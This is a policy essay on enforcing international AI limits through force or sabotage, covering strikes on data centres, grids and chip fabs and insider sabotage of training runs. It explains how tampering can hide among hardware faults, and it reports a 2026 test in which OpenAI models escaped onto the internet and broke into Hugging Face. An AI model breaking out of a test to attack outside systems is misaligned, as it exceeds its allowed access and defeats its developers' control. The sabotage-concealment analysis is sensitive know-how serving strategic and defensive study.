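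For those countries, the lawful route is through the UN Security Council. It can declare almost any situation a threat to peace and then order sanctions or authorise force, if nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member vetoes. It imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006, though it has never authorised an attack on the programme. The council could treat a small country's superintelligence project in the same way. It could not act against the United States or China, because either would veto the resolution.

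### When a data centre is a lawful target

A separate body of law governs what armed forces may attack once a war has begun, regardless of which side was wrong to start it. An object is a lawful target only if it both makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is civilian, and armed forces may not attack it.

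A data centre that processes targeting data for an army is probably a lawful target, even if a private company owns it and it also serves banks and hospitals. But the attacker must take precautions and call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. That harm could include deaths in a hospital that loses its records, although lawyers disagree about how indirect an effect the attacker has to consider.

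The Amazon data centres that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026 would not be lawful targets merely because American forces buy cloud services from Amazon. Those particular buildings would need to have supported military operations, and damaging them would need to hinder the operations rather than merely move the work to computers elsewhere. Spare capacity makes civilian services easier to restore, but it also makes a definite military advantage harder to show. The United States takes a wider view than most countries of what counts as a lawful target, and includes some economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort. That view could make attacks on its own cloud industry easier to justify.

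A frontier training run is a weaker case because an unfinished model contributes nothing to current fighting. The law also considers an object's intended future use, so a run that an army commissioned to design weapons might qualify. A general-purpose model that might someday give a country a decisive advantage probably would not, because the advantage from destroying it has to be definite.

### Washington and Beijing since May 2026

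No government has proposed anything like MIRI's treaty. Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials had held a first dialogue on AI by the time Xi visited Washington in September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

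The September visit produced commitments to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which refers to an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the two names are closer in meaning than they look. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

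Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

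At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed on one point, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This widens an understanding from 2024, when Xi and President Biden made a similar statement about nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work.

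The pledge would still let either country attack the other's AI projects if a person gave the order, and it does not limit what anyone may build. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. An incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, and Barnett and Scher list emergency communications among the measures that would make a standoff safer. But the two governments are still far from agreeing on a limit that either could enforce.

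### Who would need the threat

An obvious objection to this approach is that states need to threaten one another only when they cannot agree on limits, in which case there is no agreement for force to uphold.

States that want an agreement may still need a way to enforce it. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, two states can both prefer to hold back and still race, because each doubts the other. A credible penalty for cheating reduces that doubt. Governments also change, and a treaty that lasts for decades must hold under leaders who would not have signed it. Countries outside the agreement could also overtake members that kept their word.

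The second half fits the Soviet Union in 1946, but weaker countries have given in to threats. In 2013, under threat of US air strikes, Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and surrendered a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. But it hid part of its programme, and international inspectors later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks.

Syria could not have retaliated against the United States in any way that mattered, but China could, and the United States could retaliate against China if China were enforcing the rules. Force is therefore most useful for upholding an agreement when the two powers already support it and a much weaker country does not. It is least useful against the two powers themselves, which are the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

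The superpowers' Cold War arms control treaties had no clause allowing one side to bomb the other for cheating. The main penalty was that the other side could withdraw and start building again. An AI agreement could work the same way, but only if both countries kept enough chips and staff to resume quickly. The more they kept, the shorter the breakout time would be for a country that decided to cheat.

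## Whether a training run can be sabotaged from within

Enforcing a treaty by sabotage, like MAIM, assumes that sabotage works. Hendrycks and colleagues call it relatively easy, and the lower rungs of their escalation ladder include covert operations to degrade training runs. No state is publicly confirmed to have done this to a rival's AI. The closest evidence comes from employees who disrupted their own companies' work and from developers' published accounts of ordinary failures.

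### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of AI models. By October, posts on Chinese social media claimed that Tian had disrupted 8,000 chips and cost the company millions of dollars. ByteDance said these figures were "seriously exaggerated" and that its commercial projects and large models had not been harmed, according to Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*. The article's headline still states $10 million in damages as fact.

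ByteDance sued Tian that November for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with code on a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, which he denied at the time. Legal experts thought the sum matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. The sum is small by frontier standards. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run, a 16,000-chip cluster costs about $770,000 a day, so the claim would cover less than a day and a half of its use.

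The court awarded far less, 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and ByteDance has appealed. By October 2026 Tian had admitted the interference but disputed its extent. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), compares his account with one from former colleagues. Tian says he stopped another intern's programs about five times in ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's. The colleagues say the interference lasted four months. They say it began with a small project that used no more than 100 chips, then moved to Goku, a video-generation model that was receiving a growing share of ByteDance's resources. Three of them signed their names, and Phoenix confirmed that two are joint first authors on the Goku paper. This makes their document credible as a first-hand account, though they were also the injured party. If they are right, ByteDance's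 assurances in 2024 understated what had happened.

The colleagues say Goku's training kept failing between May and July. They reread logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines, but when only a few machines out of many malfunctioned, they could not tell whether to blame the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. The search took months because nobody was looking for a culprit. They say Tian sat in on some of the meetings about the failures. On 30 July someone investigating another fault happened to notice altered code on one machine, and the access records pointed to Tian. By the next day the team had found more suspicious code in his files.

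### From an intern to an intelligence service

The case suggests that a junior employee with ordinary access can disrupt training for some time while skilled colleagues look for a technical fault. An intelligence service could recruit or place such an employee. Iranian engineers similarly looked for technical faults while the Stuxnet worm was damaging their centrifuges.

But Tian was already inside, so his case doesn't show how hard it is for an outsider to get in, or whether a recruit could reach the most closely guarded runs. He also chose his target out of a personal grievance, whereas a state would need access to a particular project at a particular time. An intelligence service would have more skill and patience than an intern, so it might do more damage or stay hidden for longer. But it would also have more to lose from exposure, which is a reason to do less. And the team still finished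 the Goku model and published it.

A second Chinese case involved cruder damage. In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang started deleting another department's files and went home. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that staff noticed and stopped the deletion after more than 17 hours. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including AI models and their training data, and halted the department's projects. In June 2026 an appeal court upheld Wang's sentence of five years and ten months. The compensation was modest, at about 204,000 yuan. Destruction on this scale is hard to miss, and the lasting harm depends on whether the victim has copies elsewhere.

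### Why ordinary failures offer cover

Large training runs often break down. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 is still one of the most detailed accounts. Over 54 days, a run on 16,384 chips stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unplanned stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips of the same quality would have an unplanned stop about every half hour.

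A saboteur could hide among so many faults. Llama 3's training run had about eight unplanned stops a day, and chance alone would move that number up or down by about three, so nobody would notice one extra stop on a given day. Over the whole period, one extra stop a day would add 54 to an expected 419, where chance variation is only about 20. Engineers might notice that, but only if they already knew the normal rate.

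Yet stops like these do little harm. Meta's run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so it lost at most about five and a half days to interruptions. A saboteur who doubled the interruptions would have delayed the model by less than a week. Developers have since become better at recovering. In 2025 ByteDance described a three-month job on 9,600 chips that spent 97% of its time on useful training, so it lost less than three days.

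Sabotage is easier to hide if it produces wrong results than if it stops the run. A faulty chip sometimes makes an arithmetical error without reporting it, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of its unplanned stops. Google wrote in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 that engineers on earlier runs could spend many hours finding the machine responsible. For Gemini 2.5, Google automatically repeated the roughly 0.25% of steps that looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. Some deliberate errors could therefore be mistaken for accidental ones, but Google could now check a suspicious result within minutes.

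### What limits the loss

Developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model. If they save one every hour, a crash sets them back half an hour on average, plus the time it takes to restart. Hidden damage sets them back further because the latest copies contain it too. If a fault begins on day 20 of a run and the engineers discover it on day 41, they have to go back to the copy from day 20 and repeat three weeks of training. The loss therefore depends mostly on how quickly someone notices the fault and whether the developer has kept the older copies.

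Engineers watch the model's error rate throughout training, and they can use smaller models trained beforehand to predict roughly how it should fall. They will investigate a run that does much worse than predicted. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden must keep the damage within the range engineers regard as normal, which may be too little to hold the developer back much.

Running a training step again on another machine exposes a bad chip, but if the mistake is in the code or the data, the second result will be wrong in the same way. To catch such a mistake, engineers need to compare the result with one from a version of the code or data they trust. They can do this with little compute on a small model, but some flaws may not appear at that scale, and repeating a whole frontier run would take weeks or months.

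### Whether a state could trust its own AI

Research published in 2025 found that small amounts of corrupted training data can affect even large models. A government could therefore have a model that passes its tests but is still unsafe to rely on. Delaney points out that China might stop the United States from using its own AI for sensitive work by tampering with it, or just by claiming to have done so. The United States would then have a superior model but might not dare to connect it to weapons or military planning.

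A false claim of sabotage is easy to make, so American officials would have good reason to suspect a bluff. To convince them, China would have to offer evidence, and good evidence would help the developer find and repair the damage. China would also give up the anonymity that makes covert sabotage attractive. Still, a cautious commander might not need much convincing, because proving that a large model contains no hidden flaw is very hard.

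This kind of distrust would delay military use more than it would delay research. A company could keep selling the model and using it to help build the next one while the armed forces waited for a version they trusted. The delay might reassure a rival that feared conquest, but not one that feared an AI escaping its developers' control, and hidden flaws in the model could make such an escape more likely.

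### Security at the developers

Most published security standards focus on theft, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run. For example, developers often cite RAND's 2024 scale of five security levels. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. A rival trying to prevent superintelligence would presumably make sabotage a high priority.

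Anthropic's published aims in 2025 fell short of that. When it tightened its security in May of that year, it said the new standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that targeted the company specifically. One measure limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, which hinders a thief but not a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything out. Another required a second person to approve sensitive access, which would hinder both.

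Regulators have a similar focus. Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect their models against insiders and non-state attackers, among others, and the code describes the danger mainly as theft, leaks and unauthorised access. The British government's voluntary code of January 2025 addresses sabotage more directly. Under it, developers should guard against corrupted training data and keep records of how they built a system. Such records helped to expose Tian, but only after somebody happened to notice the altered code. Wang's employer had told his department that it was no longer allowed to use the system where he deleted the files, but his old login still worked.

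A July 2026 failure involved a much stronger company, OpenAI. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI's models got onto the internet during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Nobody had ordered an attack, but it shows that a leading developer could lose control of a test inside its own systems. AI agents that write and run a company's code also have much of the access that makes a human insider dangerous. Overall, the published standards give little reason to think that developers could keep out a determined state, and they cover tampering in too little detail to show what would happen once it got in.

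### AI on both sides

Any judgement of this kind goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

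In December the AI Security Institute ran a harder test, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's models had to break into a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and which contained no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts. The quickest took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

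After breaking in, a covert saboteur would still have to understand an unfamiliar training run well enough to harm it without alerting the people who watch it every day. The December test did not measure whether an attacker could do this.

Defenders are adopting the same models. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a British programme to use frontier AI in defending government systems, and cautions that tests in artificial settings give a limited understanding of real ones. Unlike most organisations, a frontier developer can use its best model to check its own systems before anyone outside has access to it. An AI that reviewed every change to the training code might have caught Tian in days. The developer's head start may last only a few months, though, and finding a weakness helps little until somebody fixes it.

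### How long a delay

Delaney's test of whether sabotage matters was a delay of six months. If the developer has good backups, crashes and crude deletion would usually delay training by only hours or days. A delay of days can matter in other conflicts. In July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise in which an AI playing China attacked American ports during a crisis over Taiwan and closed or slowed them for three to five days, which could hold up troops when they were needed. But losing five days of training would hardly matter to a company with a lead of several months, unless AI was already speeding up its research enormously.

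Hidden corruption could delay a developer by months. Suppose a developer finds at the end of a 90-day run that none of it is usable, spends a month looking for the cause and then starts again. It has lost four months. Two such failures would exceed Delaney's threshold, but after the first the developer would be looking for a saboteur. The closest public example is the months of trouble that Goku's engineers describe, which affected a research project whose actual delay nobody has published.

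A state would also have to slow more than one company, because the United States has several frontier developers and the others would carry on if one lost four months. Slowing them all would mean getting people or software into each one and staying hidden, since a discovery at one company would alert the rest. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged even one company's training run. That is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because a victim may blame a faulty chip, and a company that finds a spy has reasons to keep quiet.

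## How exposed data centres, power supplies and chip factories are

An attacker that can't get into a developer's systems can still attack its buildings, its electricity supply or the factories that make its chips. Iran has shown that a state can bomb commercial data centres and keep them out of use for months. Nobody has yet shown how such an attack would affect a frontier training run.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

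Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from another strike that morning damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted its power supply. Water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage.

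AWS divides each region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, and Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* points out that AWS had planned for the loss of only one. Three large Emirati banks, several payment companies and the delivery platform Careem reported disruption.

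Many customers were back online within days. According to the business news service EnterpriseAM, Careem and the trading app Sarwa were soon running again, as services moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down. EnterpriseAM restored its own website by moving it and recovering the missing data by hand.

Repairing the buildings took much longer. On 30 April AWS expected repairs to last several more months, and its status page still listed 31 disrupted services in the two countries (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). Iran had also kept attacking. Its Revolutionary Guards claimed at the start of April to have destroyed the Bahrain centre (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). In July they claimed to have destroyed it with cruise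 missiles (Euronews, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), so at least one of the claims must have been exaggerated.

On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that its Bahrain region was effectively offline, though most customers had set up again in other regions from backups or from copies of data they could still reach. We can't attribute the whole loss to the drones of 1 March, because there were later attacks. But six and a half months after the first strike, one of the richest companies in the world was still replacing equipment and would not say when it would finish.

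Soon after the first strikes, The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* said that the systems that kept running were the most widely distributed ones, and that Iran had failed to cause lasting disruption. The first claim has held up well, but the strikes did cause lasting disruption to the data centres themselves and to any customer who kept no copy elsewhere.

### What Iran said it wanted

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Guards had hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the US military was running Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence functions. No outsider has established whether the strikes affected any military work. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that sensitive government workloads stay in facilities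 inside the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected.

RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings served American or Israeli forces. It suggests that other motives fit the evidence better, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf, punishing American companies and making the war felt in daily life. In April the Guards described a further attack as retaliation for assassinations. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, reports that around the same time they damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and that Iran then declared 18 technology companies military targets.

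Iran came closest to threatening frontier AI in April, when its armed forces warned in a video that they could also hit Stargate UAE, a large AI site that OpenAI and others are building with the Emirati firm G42.

### Moving a bank and moving a training run

No public account of the strikes mentions a lost or delayed training run. The reported losses were in banking, payments, deliveries and business software. The strikes therefore provide little direct evidence of how far an attack would set back AI development, though they are good evidence that data centres are hard to defend and slow to repair.

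A training run should be easier to restore from backups than a bank's systems, because a bank's records change every second and it must account for every payment. A developer needs only a recent copy of the unfinished model, which it can keep on another continent, plus copies of the code and training data, which change slowly.

A frontier developer that lost a data centre couldn't easily continue a training run elsewhere. A payments app needs a modest number of ordinary servers, and AWS had those in other locations. A frontier run may need 100,000 closely connected specialised chips, and no cloud company leaves that many idle. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner firm, on how scarce computing capacity already is. The customers who moved within days are therefore weak evidence that a frontier developer could do the same. It would have to take chips from its other work or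 wait for new ones.

### The electricity supply

The size of the newest sites makes them hard to hide and hard to replace. The Modern War Institute says a traditional data centre may need 20 megawatts or more. Developers have proposed a campus in rural Utah with its own nine-gigawatt power station, 450 times that figure. The UAE's planned AI campus could eventually use a quarter as much power as the whole country uses now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

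Few grids can supply loads like these at short notice, so many developers are building power stations beside their data centres. Brookings says that American developers are doing so faster than those in most other large economies, mainly to avoid the queue for a grid connection. A site with its own power station can keep running when a distant part of the grid fails. But the station needs fuel, usually gas, and a company that relies on it alone has no second supply. One attack could also hit both the power station and the computers.

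Replacing large electrical equipment can take years even in peacetime. A White House advisory council on infrastructure reported in June 2024 that the average wait for a transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity, had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to about 120. The largest could take 210 weeks, or about four years. By 2025 buyers were also waiting years for large gas turbines. A well-connected company might get replacements sooner after an attack, especially with government help, but other buyers would then wait longer.

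Official warnings about data centres and the grid have mostly concerned the harm data centres could do to it. In July 2024 an ordinary fault on a power line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup supplies at almost the same time. This cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Nobody lost power, and the data centres worked as designed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, investigated and in September 2025 sent utilities formal recommendations on connecting and running such large loads. NERC is concerned that such sudden changes in demand will be harder to manage as data centres grow.

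### How quickly power has come back

States have attacked electricity grids many times, and the length of the blackout has depended mainly on whether the attack destroyed equipment.

In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Ukrainian engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by going to the sites and operating the equipment by hand. A second cyberattack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. On the night of 2 May 1999 NATO aircraft cut power to roughly 70% of Serbia with weapons meant to cause little permanent damage, and much of the country had power again within a day or so. NATO later attacked the grid repeatedly, and the outages lasted longer.

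Russia's bombing of Ukraine has been far more destructive. In November 2022, missile strikes disconnected every nuclear power station that Ukraine still controlled. Engineers reconnected them within about two days, but households and factories faced rolling power cuts all winter. In the spring of 2024, Ukraine lost about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half the previous winter's peak demand. The grid still worked because crews kept repairing it and neighbouring countries sent electricity and spare parts.

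A developer that saves its work often would lose most of a day to a six-hour blackout. A winter of rolling power cuts would make large-scale training in the affected area nearly pointless. On this record, though, a state could expect to cause delays of months only through sustained bombing, which it couldn't pass off as an accident. Cyberattacks, which it might hope to keep anonymous, have caused delays of hours. Hackers may have become more capable since 2016, and AI is probably helping them, but no publicly known cyberattack has kept a large area without power for weeks.

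### One island's factories

An attack on a chip factory would take effect more slowly than one on a data centre, but it could do more damage to AI in the end.

The commonly cited figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors describes manufacturing capacity in 2019, when only Taiwan and South Korea could make them. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association later estimated that Taiwan's share was 69% in 2022 and would fall to 47% by 2032, while the United States' share would rise from zero to 28%. These figures include chips for phones and laptops. For AI chips, dependence on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, is closer to complete.

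TSMC is adding capacity outside Taiwan, but slowly. It began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. In 2025 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion and said that about 30% of its most advanced capacity would eventually be there. That October, TSMC and Nvidia celebrated the first wafer made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Making chips in Arizona therefore reduces dependence on Taiwan less than it seems to if they still have to be packaged there.

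Taiwan's earthquakes give some idea of how fabs recover from shocks. After the April 2024 earthquake, the strongest there in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. It estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion (about $90 million). A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost the company more, about NT$5.3 billion, because it struck closer to some of the most advanced fabs and ruined more unfinished chips. In the much deadlier 1999 earthquake, fabs lost power for days and took a few weeks to get back to normal.

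These recoveries depended on conditions that a war might remove. TSMC's buildings stood, its engineers came back to work, and suppliers could fly in parts and specialists. If missiles destroyed a leading fab, the Arizona timetable of more than three years would be a better guide to the delay than the ten hours of 2024. TSMC can build faster in Taiwan than in Arizona, but probably not during a war.

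### Whether the Gulf war reached the chipmakers

The Iran war was a mild test of how fabs cope when imports fail. Soliman (2026), of the Middle East Institute, notes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the fighting interrupted shipments of oil and liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz. Chipmakers rely on the Gulf for helium and, in Taiwan, for gas to generate electricity. Before the war, Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium, which producers separate from natural gas and fabs use for cooling. It also supplied around 30% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas, and Taiwan generates nearly half of its electricity from gas.

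The war interrupted trade that chipmakers rely on, but no leading chipmaker is publicly known to have stopped production because of it. Fabs keep stocks of helium and recycle some of it, and the United States produces more helium than Qatar. Taiwan could buy gas from other countries if it paid enough. A blockade of Taiwan would be much harder to withstand, because it would stop all imports at once and keep finished chips from leaving.

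### Breaking the nest

Some strategists have proposed using the fabs' fragility as a deterrent. In "Broken Nest", a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to make the island worthless to an invader, above all by destroying TSMC's factories. McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could still be sure of defeating an invasion, so they wanted a threat of punishment that Beijing would believe. They suggested making the destruction automatic, so that China couldn't hope for a last-minute change of mind.

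Taiwanese officials disliked the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in October 2022 that there was no need to blow anything up, because TSMC couldn't operate without foreign parts and equipment such as ASML's machines. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had made a similar point a few months earlier. When an American congressman mentioned the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities. Their opposition is understandable, because the plan would require Taiwan to wreck its own economy when it most needs help, and would give its people reason to think their ally cares more about the factories than about them.

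Chen's argument also weakens the proposal, because the threat to destroy captured fabs adds little if they would stop working anyway. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines remotely if China invaded, and that ASML had reassured the Dutch government about this. Neither company confirmed the report. If it is right, the two companies could stop an invader from using the machines without blowing them up, and could perhaps restart them if Taiwan survived.

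Any of these plans would hurt the United States badly, and destroying the fabs to hold back Chinese AI would be close to self-defeating. American developers buy most of TSMC's AI chips, while export controls already keep the best ones from China. Losing the fabs would cut off nearly all new chips for American laboratories and leave China relying on weaker chips that it mostly makes itself. China has also claimed Taiwan since long before the island made chips, so the prospect of getting no chips may not matter much to its leaders.

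### Losing chips and losing deliveries

Losing a chip factory reduces the supply of new chips, as an embargo does, whereas bombing a data centre destroys existing chips.

Suppose a state has 100 units of compute and adds 10 a month. An attack that destroys 30 units sets its growth back three months. If instead the state is not attacked but receives no new chips for a year, no training run has to stop, but it ends the year with 100 units rather than 220. That loss of 120 units is larger than if an attacker had destroyed every data centre the state had at the start.

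The attack reduces computing more at first. After one month the attacked state has 80 units and the embargoed state has 100. They are level after three months, and then the embargoed state falls behind. Its total loss takes six months to catch up. The attacked state has 30 fewer units each month than it would otherwise have had, so its total loss after t months is 30t. If deliveries would have arrived steadily, the embargoed state's total loss is 5t². Both totals reach 180 after six months, and by the end of the year the embargoed state has lost 720 and the attacked state 360.

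Cutting off deliveries therefore gains nothing for a state that thinks its rival is weeks away from something dangerous. If a state is instead worried about the balance of power in five years, it would gain little from bombing one data centre, particularly if the rival is building fast. A rival adding 30 units a month would make up the loss in one month.

The example assumes that the state can put new chips to work as soon as they arrive, but they need a building with power and cooling. Amazon had not restored its Gulf sites by September, even though it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. The example also leaves out the delay before destroying a fab has any effect, since an advanced chip spends several months in production and packaging. Unlike an embargo on one country, the loss of Taiwan's fabs would affect nearly everyone.

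### Concrete and missile defences

Governments and companies can make data centres harder to destroy, but doing so takes money and time. Rivals might also find it threatening, though that is a less immediate obstacle. Larry Hall, who sells bunker space in Kansas, estimates that building underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building from scratch on the surface. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) puts the price of a shelter the size of a city block at about $200 million, before power, cooling and servers. Hall has an interest in the business, but even if his estimate is badly wrong, the shelter would cost little compared with the equipment inside it. Soliman puts the cost of a single gigawatt of compute at $30–50 billion, so five such shelters would add only 2–3%.

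The delay is more serious. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary one. If burying its new data centres delayed a state's whole programme by a year, the state would lose as much compute as in the year-long embargo above, and four times as much as the attack destroyed. It makes more sense to bury only the few sites that matter most. Burial also doesn't solve the power problem. Brookings warns that hardening may not reliably protect a site against a long campaign by cheap drones or against damage to the power supply outside.

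Air defence can protect the power supply as well as the building. According to Soliman, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones hit something. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". I would put it less strongly, because a defence that stops 95% of that many drones still lets about 250 through, and some of them hit Amazon sites. If 20 drones attacked one site and each had a 5% chance of getting through, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Whether one hit matters depends on where it lands and how much spare equipment the site has.

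The UAE seems to have decided that it needs several kinds of protection. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the UAE's five-gigawatt data centre campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground, and the redesign includes air defences. Reuters couldn't establish how this would affect the cost or timetable, and G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

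Soliman argues that the strikes failed in their purpose, since Gulf governments are still investing and plan decades ahead. That may be true of the governments, but their American partners have been more cautious. In September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the fifth of the campus it was expected to take, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the only reason.

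### Training in several places at once

The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that copying data to another region is the cheapest way to protect it. Protecting a training run this way means spreading the computation across regions, which is harder because the chips have to keep combining their results.

In the usual training method, groups of chips work on different batches of data and combine their results before the next step. Distance between the groups adds little delay, because a signal in optical fibre covers 2,000 kilometres in about a hundredth of a second, and a training step in a large run can take several seconds. The amount of data is more of a problem. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, the groups must share about two terabytes at every step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a very expensive link that carries ten terabits a second.

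The largest companies can afford to spread a training run over several sites. Google said in 2025 that it had trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres, and in November of that year Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same jobs. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that a company could spread a ten-gigawatt run, far larger than any at the time, over about two dozen American sites, and that the network would cost little compared with the data centres. Other methods need much less network capacity. In 2023 Google DeepMind described one in which each site trains by itself for hundreds of steps before sharing its results, which cut traffic between sites about 500-fold with little loss of quality in small models. Volunteers and start-ups have used such methods to train models over the ordinary internet, but in late 2025 Epoch found that their largest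 runs still used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier ones.

Companies spread their training across sites mainly because no single place has enough electricity, but doing so also limits what an attacker can do. Suppose a run on four equal sites has 30 days left when it loses one of them. The other three can finish in 40 days, so the attack delays the run by ten days plus the time it takes to reorganise. If the whole run had been on one site, the developer would have had to find another of the same size. Google's system already does something similar on a smaller scale: when a group of chips fails, the rest carry on within tens of seconds.

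Splitting a training run across several sites means more buildings to guard, more cables to maintain and more places where something can go wrong. It also gives an attacker that only wants to interrupt the run more targets to choose from. But an attacker that wants to stop the run would have to hit several sites, perhaps hundreds of kilometres apart and owned by different companies, and that would look much more like the start of a war than a single strike on a remote building would.

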